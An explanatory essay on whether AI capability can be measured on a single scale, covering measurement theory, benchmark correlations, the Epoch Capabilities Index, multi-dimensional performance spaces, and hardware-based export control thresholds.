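# Can AI capability be measured as a single quantity? Capability scales, performance spaces and export control thresholds

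## Scales, benchmarks and chip specifications

The capability of an AI system is what it can do on stated tasks under stated conditions. Researchers and companies often speak of it as an amount, saying that one model has more of it than another or that the whole field is gaining it faster than before. Researchers disagree about whether capability is a quantity in the way that heat and weight are. Some place every AI system on one scale, others describe systems by the different kinds of performance they reach, and others deny that capability has a unit at all.

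The dispute matters outside research because governments now limit access to advanced AI, and whoever drafts such a limit has to specify a number. A recent example is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls. Under this rule, in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's reason is that a company with that much computing power can train and run AI models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The threshold, however, is based on hardware. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues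 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a figure that regulators compute from the speed of the chips. This figure is a good proxy for what models can do only if capability reliably increases with it.

### Three kinds of scale

The usual classification of the ways numbers can represent things comes from a dispute in psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and made little progress toward agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to settle the dispute by asking how a set of numbers can be changed without losing the information in them.

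The numbers on an ordinal scale can be changed in almost any way that preserves their order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. Stevens's example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which ranks each mineral above those it can scratch, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. *Hard Headedness* (2014), a text on measurement, lists these ranks beside a second set of hardness units, in which talc is 1, gypsum 2, corundum 400 and diamond 1,500. Talc and gypsum are one Mohs rank apart, as are corundum and diamond, but in the second set of units the differences are 1 and 1,100.

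Averages of ranks are unreliable for the same reason. On the Mohs scale, corundum (9) and talc (1) average 5, while topaz (8) and calcite (3) average 5.5, which makes topaz and calcite the harder pair. In the other units, corundum and talc average about 200 and topaz and calcite about 105, which reverses the order. Averaging an AI model's rankings across several tests carries the same risk.

An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same amount of warming as going from 20 °C to 30 °C, and going from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice as much. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, so the second is no longer double the first, though equal steps remain equal. More generally, we can replace each value *x* on an interval scale with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, without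 losing any information.

A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so changing units can only multiply values by a constant (*x* becomes *ax*). A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, and this is still true in feet or inches.

An ordinal scale supports "better", an interval scale supports "better by twice as much", and only a ratio scale supports "twice as good". The claim that AI progress is accelerating requires at least an interval scale, because it depends on comparing the sizes of successive steps. A legal threshold only sorts systems into those above a line and those below it, so an ordinal scale is enough, provided it ranks systems by whatever the law is meant to limit.

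Not everyone accepts Stevens's scheme. The physicist Norman Campbell held that mere ordering did not count as measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the scheme as a guide to which statistics an analyst may compute. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists who average ordinal data often get useful results. A property can also move to a higher type of scale. The Brinell and Vickers tests, in which a machine presses a ball or a point into a surface, measure hardness on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. The lack of a unit today may therefore reflect the limits of current instruments, or there may be no underlying quantity for a better instrument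 to measure.

### What a benchmark score is

Most of the evidence about AI capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. For instance, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, GSM8K has school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right.

A score is on a ratio scale when it counts right answers, since 20% is twice as many as 10%. The ratio is harder to interpret when the score is used to measure an ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that if one person gets six questions out of ten right on a maths test and another gets four, nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

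Scores also have a floor and a ceiling. A model that guesses at random among four options will score about 25%, so a model with a score near 25% may know nothing about the subject. On a test without options, a model with modest ability can score zero because the questions are too hard, which makes it look the same as a model with no ability. Two models that answer everything correctly may still differ a great deal in ability, and the useful range tends to end before 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once the leading models pass 90%, and gauges how informative it still is by the spread of scores among models from the same period. As the spread goes to zero, the benchmark stops distinguishing between models. Flattening scores on an old benchmark are therefore weak evidence that AI progress is slowing. Researchers respond by writing harder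 benchmarks, sometimes within months, so any record that covers several years has to link different tests.

Researchers use correlation to relate benchmarks to one another. Two benchmarks correlate when models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. To calculate the usual coefficient, *r*, they express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average, multiply each model's two values together, and average the products over the models. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the scores have no straight-line tendency either way and 1 means they all lie on one rising line when plotted against each other. Krakauer found that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean of 0.82. The lowest correlation was 0.42, between a set of common-sense sentence puzzles and a set of competition mathematics problems, and the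 highest was 0.96.

### Spearman's general factor

Psychologists knew this pattern long before AI models existed. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolchildren's marks with their ability to tell two musical notes apart. Among preparatory-school boys who took music lessons, pitch discrimination correlated most strongly with marks in Classics (0.66) and French (0.65), less with English (0.54) and least with mathematics (0.45). The school subjects also correlated with one another, in nearly the same order of strength. Spearman explained this by proposing that all these abilities drew, in differing degrees, on one "common fundamental Function", which later psychologists called the general factor, or *g*. If one test correlates 0.9 with the factor and another correlates 0.8, and the two share nothing else, they will correlate with each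 other at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

A general factor is a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, and it may or may not reflect a single underlying cause. In human test batteries, it typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations would arise without a single cause if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

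Correlations can also mislead when both measures depend on a third factor, as Spearman found. In one small group, sharper senses at first seemed to go with lower intelligence, at a correlation of −0.39. Both were strongly related to age, and when Spearman removed its effect, the correlation became +0.41. The group was too small to establish much else. For AI models, release date has a similar effect. Models have gone from bad to good at nearly everything over time, and as Krakauer notes, this alone pushes the correlations up. The models have also learned from much the same text, and their developers tune them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. A mean correlation of 0.82 is therefore consistent with a single ability behind the scores, but many separate abilities improving over the same few years might produce roughly the same figure.

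### Performance spaces

A performance space is a set of axes, such as task, quality, speed, cost and reliability, for plotting what a technology can do without adding its abilities together. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. Krakauer uses similar language in suggesting that different forms of intelligence, animal or artificial, may occupy "different subspaces of competence".

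In a performance space for translation, one point might be a ten-page contract translated in ten seconds for a few cents, with perhaps one serious error. Another might be the same contract translated in two days for several hundred dollars, with no serious errors. A technology occupies the region containing every combination it can reach. If translation software can reach every point that a human translator can, and others besides, it is better, and this comparison requires no unit of measurement. If each can reach points that the other cannot, neither is better overall until someone decides how much a day's delay or a serious error matters. A law firm and a tourist will decide differently without either being wrong about the software.

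### From chip to task

Export controls apply at a much earlier stage than benchmarks, to the chips used to train and run AI models. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first built for computer graphics. GPUs suit AI because training or running a model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can divide that work among many arithmetic units operating at once. Four chip specifications matter for what follows.

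Peak compute is the most arithmetic operations a chip can do per second. It is the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each can do per tick of the chip's clock, times the ticks per second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that each unit in the first generation of NVIDIA's Tensor Cores could do 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick. A chip reaches its peak only if every unit has numbers ready at every tick. The peak also depends on how many bits each number has. Numbers with 16 bits take half the memory of 32-bit ones and are generally faster to process, so a peak figure means little without the bit length.

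Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory per second. When it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit peak compute in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took well over three years to double. At those rates, peak compute grows about 127-fold in a decade and memory bandwidth about 8-fold.

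Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can exchange with other chips per second. It matters because large models need many chips working together, and US officials have used it as a separate criterion for export controls. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* lists an entry in the October 2022 rules that covers chips exchanging 150 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, not counting traffic with ordinary working memory.

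Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, reflects how finely a factory can manufacture chips but is a poor guide to how the designer used the transistors. A phone processor can have a higher transistor density than a data-centre GPU but only a small fraction of its peak compute.

From these specifications to anything a law might care about, the chain runs: chip → cluster → training compute → model → task. A cluster is a large group of connected chips. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model, and one can estimate it as

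number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training.

A thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days if they run at 40% of that peak, and half as many if they run at 20%.

Each link between a chip's specifications and a model's performance on a task can be weak. Slow connections or frequent breakdowns can waste much of the computing capacity of the chips in a cluster. The amount of training compute a cluster supplies depends on the share of peak performance it achieves and the length of the run, neither of which is in the chip's specifications, and the owner may prefer to use the cluster for running finished models. Developers with better methods or better data get a better model from the same number of operations. The model's performance on a task then depends on the tools, instructions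 and working time that its users give it. Identical chips may also be used for tasks that regulators treat differently. BIS left commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, out of its new licence requirement for data centres on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

Suppose that each of the four links between chip and task had a correlation of 0.8, that all the relations were linear, and that each stage depended only on the one before. The correlation between chip and task would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. That is enough for more hardware to be a sign of more capability, but far too weak to infer twice the capability from twice the hardware. That inference would require every link to be close to a law of nature, a point that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*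 makes about measurement in general.

Researchers who favour one capability scale think benchmark scores rise and fall together closely enough for a single number to hold most of the information. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it fits to dozens of benchmarks. Researchers who prefer to describe performance spaces think a single number leaves out what a buyer or regulator most needs to know, which is what tasks a system can do, how well, how fast and at what cost. Those who hold that capability has no fixed unit can accept a ranking of models or a list of separate scores, but they regard the distance between two models on any index as a product of the method used to build the index. The disagreement is about whether the correlations between benchmarks come from a common ability or a common history, and whether equal steps along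 an index represent equal amounts of anything. For export controls, it also depends on how closely the ranking of AI systems corresponds to the specifications of the chips behind them.

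## The case for one capability scale

The case for a single scale starts with how well one benchmark predicts another. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. Epoch used ranks instead of raw scores because scores on one benchmark may level off near 100% while scores on another are still rising, so the raw scores lie along a curve even if both benchmarks put the models in the same order.

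Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. Benchmarks from the same category typically correlated at 0.79, and those from different categories at 0.68. A maths benchmark is therefore almost as good a guide to how models rank at coding as another coding benchmark is. If ability at maths were unrelated to ability at coding, the second figure would be near zero. Epoch reads the pattern as "pointing to a common factor driving AI capabilities".

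Spearman's multiplication rule gives a rough idea of how closely a single number could track benchmark scores. If two benchmarks were related only through a common factor, and each correlated with it equally strongly, that correlation would have to be about 0.85 to produce a correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does slightly better, with a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in the study. Some of that correlation is automatic, because each benchmark's scores go into the index. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so the index is a poor guide to at least one benchmark.

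As with Krakauer's eight benchmarks, the spread of release dates raises these correlations, and Epoch warns that benchmarks spanning a long period tend to correlate more. The time-horizon benchmark from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, so it is almost certain to correlate with other benchmarks that cover many years. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests. Many of the correlations are also based on only a few models.

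The evidence for a single scale supports comparisons across years better than comparisons between rival models. Someone who wants to know how far the best model of 2026 is ahead of the best model of 2023 can use a single scale without knowing why the scores rose together. The common trend doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month, and one number may not show the differences that remain.

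### From a score to a position

The simplest single number would be an average of benchmark scores, but it can misrank models because they are not all tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose a strong model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a much harder one, for an average of 57.5%. A weaker model that was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 80% would rank higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this problem by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. Google DeepMind funded the paper and collaborated on it with Epoch AI. Epoch AI compares the method to Elo ratings in chess, where puzzles as well as players can have ratings. A player who solves puzzles rated 2,000 about half the time is probably a 2,000-rated player, even if they have never played anyone else who tried those puzzles.

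The method gives each model one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, its difficulty *D* and its steepness *a*. The predicted score is

score = logistic(*a* × (*C* − *D*)), where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, *x* is 0 and the predicted score is 50%. Near that point, the score rises almost linearly with capability. Further out it levels off, towards a ceiling of 100% when the benchmark is too easy for the model and a floor of 0% when it is too hard.

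When *a* = 1, taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers converts a score back into a position. A score of 88% gives 0.88 / 0.12 ≈ 7.3, whose logarithm is about 2, so the model is about 2 units above the benchmark. A score of 27% gives 0.27 / 0.73 ≈ 0.37, whose logarithm is about −1, which puts the model about 1 unit below.

### Joining tests through shared models

Suppose the strong model above scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, the hard one must be about 3 units more difficult than the easy one. Now suppose a third model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%. That puts it 1 unit above the hard benchmark, 4 units above the easy one and 2 units above the strong model. Its predicted score on the easy benchmark is 98%. One model with scores on both benchmarks is enough to link them, and a chain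 of such links can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

In practice the steepness is also unknown, and estimating it takes several models. Suppose other tests put two models 2 units apart. If they score 27% and 73% on a new benchmark, its steepness is 1. If they score 12% and 88%, its steepness is 2. A benchmark is steep when its tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short stretch of the scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (puzzles with coloured grids). A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but it is useful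 over a narrower range than WeirdML.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings, but still more than five scores for every number they had to estimate. A standard program took a few seconds to find the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time in the results comes from the scores themselves.

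The current ECI keeps the formula but uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the mean and a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range provide little information about the model's capability. By mid-2026 the index used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

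### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

The formula depends on *C* and *D* only through the gap between them. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every steepness is halved. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero point and the size of its unit, because the scores cannot determine them.

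Ho and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a set of common-sense sentence puzzles, and set that benchmark's steepness to 1. The ECI instead fixes the scores of two models, much as Celsius fixed the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. These models were at 1.81 and 2.65 on the WinoGrande scale, so one unit on that scale equals roughly 24 ECI points. The conversion is approximate because the two fits used different data.

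A score of 150 therefore has no meaning on its own, and it does not represent 15% more capability than a score of 130. But Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. Under the formula, a gain of a given size multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model started. On ARC-AGI, a 10-point gain multiplies that ratio by about eight. If the logistic curve is the right one, the ECI is an interval scale, though critics of its units reply that the equal steps come from the choice of curve.

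Benchmark results can also show what a value on the scale means in practice. In an earlier version of its data, Epoch AI put the original GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K's school arithmetic and 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems. GPT-5, at 150, scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. A reader who knows these tests can tell roughly what the 24-point difference means in mathematics.

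### How much the single number loses

If one number per model were enough, the formula would reproduce the actual scores almost exactly. Ho and colleagues measured how close it came using R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for. The average was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so the figures are stronger evidence that the scale summarises existing results well than that it would predict results on a new kind of test.

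METR's time horizons provide a more independent check, because they were not among the 38 benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the line on the remaining 40%, where R² was 0.85. When they predicted time horizons from a single benchmark instead, the median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The few benchmarks that did better than the combined scale had data on at most 13 models. This is good evidence for pooling benchmarks but weaker evidence for a single ability, because the comparison mixes older and newer models and so has the same problem with release dates as the correlations.

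The largest prediction errors included two on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a geography test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images.

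Models with similar index values can perform very differently on a single benchmark. In the earlier ECI data, Falcon-180B had an index value of 114.0 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had 113.6. Falcon scored 54% on GSM8K and the Qwen model scored 84%, so their index values would have been little help in choosing between them for arithmetic.

Ho and colleagues do not dispute any of this. One of their headings is "AI capabilities cannot be fully described by a single number", and they call the assumption behind their formula false. They adopted it to see whether the simplest version of an untried method would be informative. They think it was, because the capability values predicted most benchmark scores well and the rankings matched what users of the models would expect.

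### Trends, forecasts and accelerations

A scale that covers several years lets researchers measure a rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that record-setting models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Through the scale's link to time horizons, this rate corresponds to task length doubling every four or five months.

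Extended to October 2028, the line reaches about 4.4 units, which Ho and colleagues translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. A similar forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

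They also used the scale to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. Among models that share a training recipe, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope, estimated from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, was 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm. Leading models improved by about 0.297 units a year more than their compute would explain. Dividing this by the slope and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year developers needed roughly a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability. This estimate is very uncertain, and the annual reduction in compute ranged from none to fiftyfold depending on the family used for the slope.

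The most policy-relevant use of a single scale is detecting an acceleration in AI progress, which might happen if AI systems began to automate AI research. A series of quickly saturated benchmarks is poor evidence of acceleration because nobody knows how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty. Ho and colleagues tested their scale on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, they detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the same procedure reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A detection can justify a closer look at the evidence, but with so many false positives it would be a bad trigger for an automatic legal restriction.

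On real data, the procedure found a break in April 2024. Progress went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. Epoch AI later found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in the same month, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The sizes of these accelerations differ widely, but progress sped up on both measures within six months of each other. Because the two measures are built so differently, this makes it less likely that the break came only from the way Epoch combines benchmarks.

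### Where the leading models stand

The table gives ECI values for some of the models that led the index, from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
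| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Leading models without step-by-step reasoning had gained about 6 points a year, and leading reasoning models about 14. Extending the trend line for the reasoning models, the last of them from June 2026, gave a forecast of 167.2 for 22 October, with a 90% prediction interval of 163.7 to 173.1. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. The forecast was therefore good, at least over four months. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top.

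Comparisons of this kind would be impossible with any one benchmark. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for roughly a year and that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. But the index has limited precision. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus, which overtook GPT-4, was ahead of it by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either value. Claude Fable 5's interval is more than 6 points wide, which is over five months of progress at 14 points a year. The index can show that the leaders of 2026 are well ahead of those of 2025, but it often cannot show which of the current leaders is best.

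ECI values also change after publication, because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together and new results can shift old estimates. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 was at 164 when GPT-6 Astra first took the lead with 166. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 was at 166. A law that used an ECI value as its threshold would have to specify the version of the index.

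Epoch also publishes separate indices for particular fields, on the same scale, which show differences that the main index hides. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra therefore led by 2 points overall while trailing by 3 in one of the most commercially important fields. Even so, all these scores were far above those of any model from 2024, and a single scale is good at recording that kind of difference.

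### A summary without a single cause

The ECI's method does not assume that models have a single underlying ability, although Epoch's comparison to an IQ test and talk of a common factor can suggest one. The formula would fit just as well if the scores came from Thomson's many small, overlapping abilities, or from separate abilities that improved together. Determining how many abilities the scores reflect is a task for factor analysis.

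A single capability scale is comparable to a consumer price index. Rents, bread prices and train fares have different causes, but they rise together often enough that one figure for inflation is worth publishing. People who need to know the price of bread look it up separately. The single-scale view is strongest when its holders claim only that models keep roughly the same order from one benchmark to the next, and that the ECI records this order over a longer period than any one benchmark can.

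They need not claim that the index covers everything a user cares about. Ho and colleagues point out that it leaves out speed and price, and that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The weights are partly accidental, since splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence without adding any information. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. Epoch says that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This last limit is serious for export controls, because a model good at little except designing pathogens could score well below a threshold on a general scale.

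A place at the top of the index also doesn't mean that a model can do a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. This doesn't contradict their positions on the scale, because the scale doesn't specify what score an adequate employee would get. The single-scale view would have a bigger problem if benchmark scores stopped correlating, so that a gain in mathematics no longer made a gain in programming likely. The predictions would then become less and less accurate, and the index would lose its value as a summary, whatever had caused the earlier correlation.

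## The case for describing many performance spaces

Most decisions about a technology concern a particular use, and a technology that is excellent for one use can be poor for another. Researchers who describe performance spaces therefore want to record where each system performs well before anyone combines the results. Innovation economists described aircraft, motorcycles and microcomputers this way long before large language models existed.

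### Goods as bundles of characteristics

Lancaster (1976), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, set out a theory from the 1960s in which people have preferences over the characteristics of goods, not the goods themselves. Each good supplies several characteristics in fixed proportions. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, describes this as treating a product as a bundle of characteristics. A car buyer, for example, gets the car's speed, luggage space and fuel bills together. Two buyers can agree on every fact about two cars and still prefer different ones, because they value the characteristics differently.

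Saviotti and Metcalfe (1984), in *A theoretical approach to the construction of technological output indicators*, adapted the idea to measuring innovation. They described a product by its technical characteristics, the services it performs and the methods used to produce it. Frenken and Leydesdorff (2010) explain in *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* that producers control the technical characteristics directly, while users look at the services when they decide what to buy. They count an aircraft's engine power, wing span and fuselage length as technical characteristics, and its speed, range and take-off weight as services.

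The map from technical characteristics to services is many-to-many. A more powerful engine can make an aircraft faster or let it lift more, but it may also burn more fuel, which raises the airline's costs. Speed also depends on much more than the engine. Douglas made its DC6 faster than the DC4 by pressurising the cabin, which let the aircraft fly higher. Knowing either engine power or speed therefore isn't enough to work out the other. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) cites similar findings for mobile phones, where one group of technical attributes supports several services. The size of an AI model and the specifications of the chips behind it are also technical characteristics, and users care about them only for the services they make possible.

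### Aircraft with different strengths

The Douglas DC3 of 1936 flew at 274 km/h and had a range of 1,650 km. Over the next 20 years, up to the DC7, Douglas doubled the speed of its propeller aircraft and increased their range fivefold. The French Caravelle, a jet introduced in 1955, could fly at more than 775 km/h and had a range of 1,740 km. It was about 40% faster than the DC7 but had only about a fifth of the range. Which aircraft was more capable depends on the route. Frenken and Leydesdorff give the Caravelle's short range as one reason it failed in the market.

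A description with several axes can still leave out the one that matters. The de Havilland Canada Otter, introduced in 1951, could use runways too short for standard aircraft, and its maker had a monopoly on aircraft of this kind until the 1970s. Frenken and Leydesdorff's data cover six characteristics but not the length of runway an aircraft needs, so an analyst who compared aircraft only on those six would have missed the reason people bought the Otter.

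Frenken and Leydesdorff also measured how closely one aircraft resembled a scaled version of another. They calculated the ratio between every pair of characteristics, such as speed to range, for each of 143 designs. If all the ratios are the same for two aircraft, one is a scaled copy of the other, and a single number, the scale factor, describes the whole difference. A single number describes less of the difference as the ratios diverge.

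In their data, the aircraft industry went through two cycles, one for propeller aircraft and one for jets. In each, manufacturers first tried very different designs and later converged on similar proportions. A single scale can therefore describe a technology well in one decade and badly in the next. A technology can also become more varied as its span of performance widens. In *Variety and economic development*, Frenken, Saviotti and Trommetter found that the variety of aircraft rose as their span of performance grew, much as a larger habitat has room for more ecological niches. Helicopter innovations hardly widened the span, and the variety of helicopters fell.

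### When the ranking depends on the weights

The same problem arises for any two AI systems whose strengths differ. Suppose system A scores 80 on drafting contracts, 40 on writing code and 60 on translation, while system B scores 70, 75 and 55. With equal weights, A averages 60 and B averages 66.7, so B leads. A law firm might instead give contracts a weight of 0.6, code 0.1 and translation 0.3. The totals are then

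A: 0.6 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 70

B: 0.6 × 70 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.3 × 55 = 66

and A leads. Neither system has changed, and more testing wouldn't settle which is better.

For any weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ that add up to 1, A's lead is 10*w*₁ − 35*w*₂ + 5*w*₃. A is ahead whenever code has less than 12.5% of the weight, and B is ahead whenever it has more than about 22%. In between, the result depends on how the user divides the remaining weight between contracts and translation. Equal weights are also a choice, and so is the mix of benchmarks behind an index such as the ECI.

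If A beat B on all three tasks, A would lead under any weights. Even when each system leads on some tasks, the differences may be too small to matter to most users. If B scored 45 on code instead of 75, it could lead only for users who gave code more than half the weight. A single ranking will therefore suit most people when systems have similar relative strengths or users have similar needs, and the case for performance spaces is strongest when both differ a lot.

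### Speed, cost and reliability

Benchmark scores mostly measure the quality of answers, but users often care as much about other things, such as price. Suppose system A gets 80% of contracts right and charges $4 for each, while system B gets 70% right and charges 50 cents. If an error costs $10 to fix, a contract costs $6 on average with A and $3.50 with B. If an error costs $100, the averages are $24 and $30.50. A is cheaper overall only when an error costs more than $35, so a buyer who knows only that A is more accurate can't tell which one to use.

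Speed often works as a minimum requirement. A live interpreter has no use for a system that takes a minute per sentence, however good its translations are. Combining the axes in a weighted average would be wrong here, because it would let high quality make up for the delay.

Reliability includes how predictable the errors are as well as how many there are. Suppose two systems each process 70% of a company's invoices correctly. One fails on every handwritten invoice and no others, and the other fails at random. The company can give the handwritten invoices to its staff and leave the rest to the first system. With the second system, the staff would have to check every invoice.

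Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a less capable system with predictable failures can be easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. They report that business leaders often rank reliability above cost and capability as a barrier to adopting AI.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

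Benchmark scores make poor axes for a model's capability profile because most benchmarks test a mixture of abilities, and a score can also change with the difficulty of the questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the individual questions instead. *Nature* published the method, called ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), in 2026.

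ADeLe has 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need to do it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a written description and three example questions for every level. In a well-known psychological test, a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

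GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. A panel of five people rated a sample, and the average rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the panel's consensus was 0.86. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the scales in much the same way as people do, though it doesn't show that the scales divide up ability correctly.

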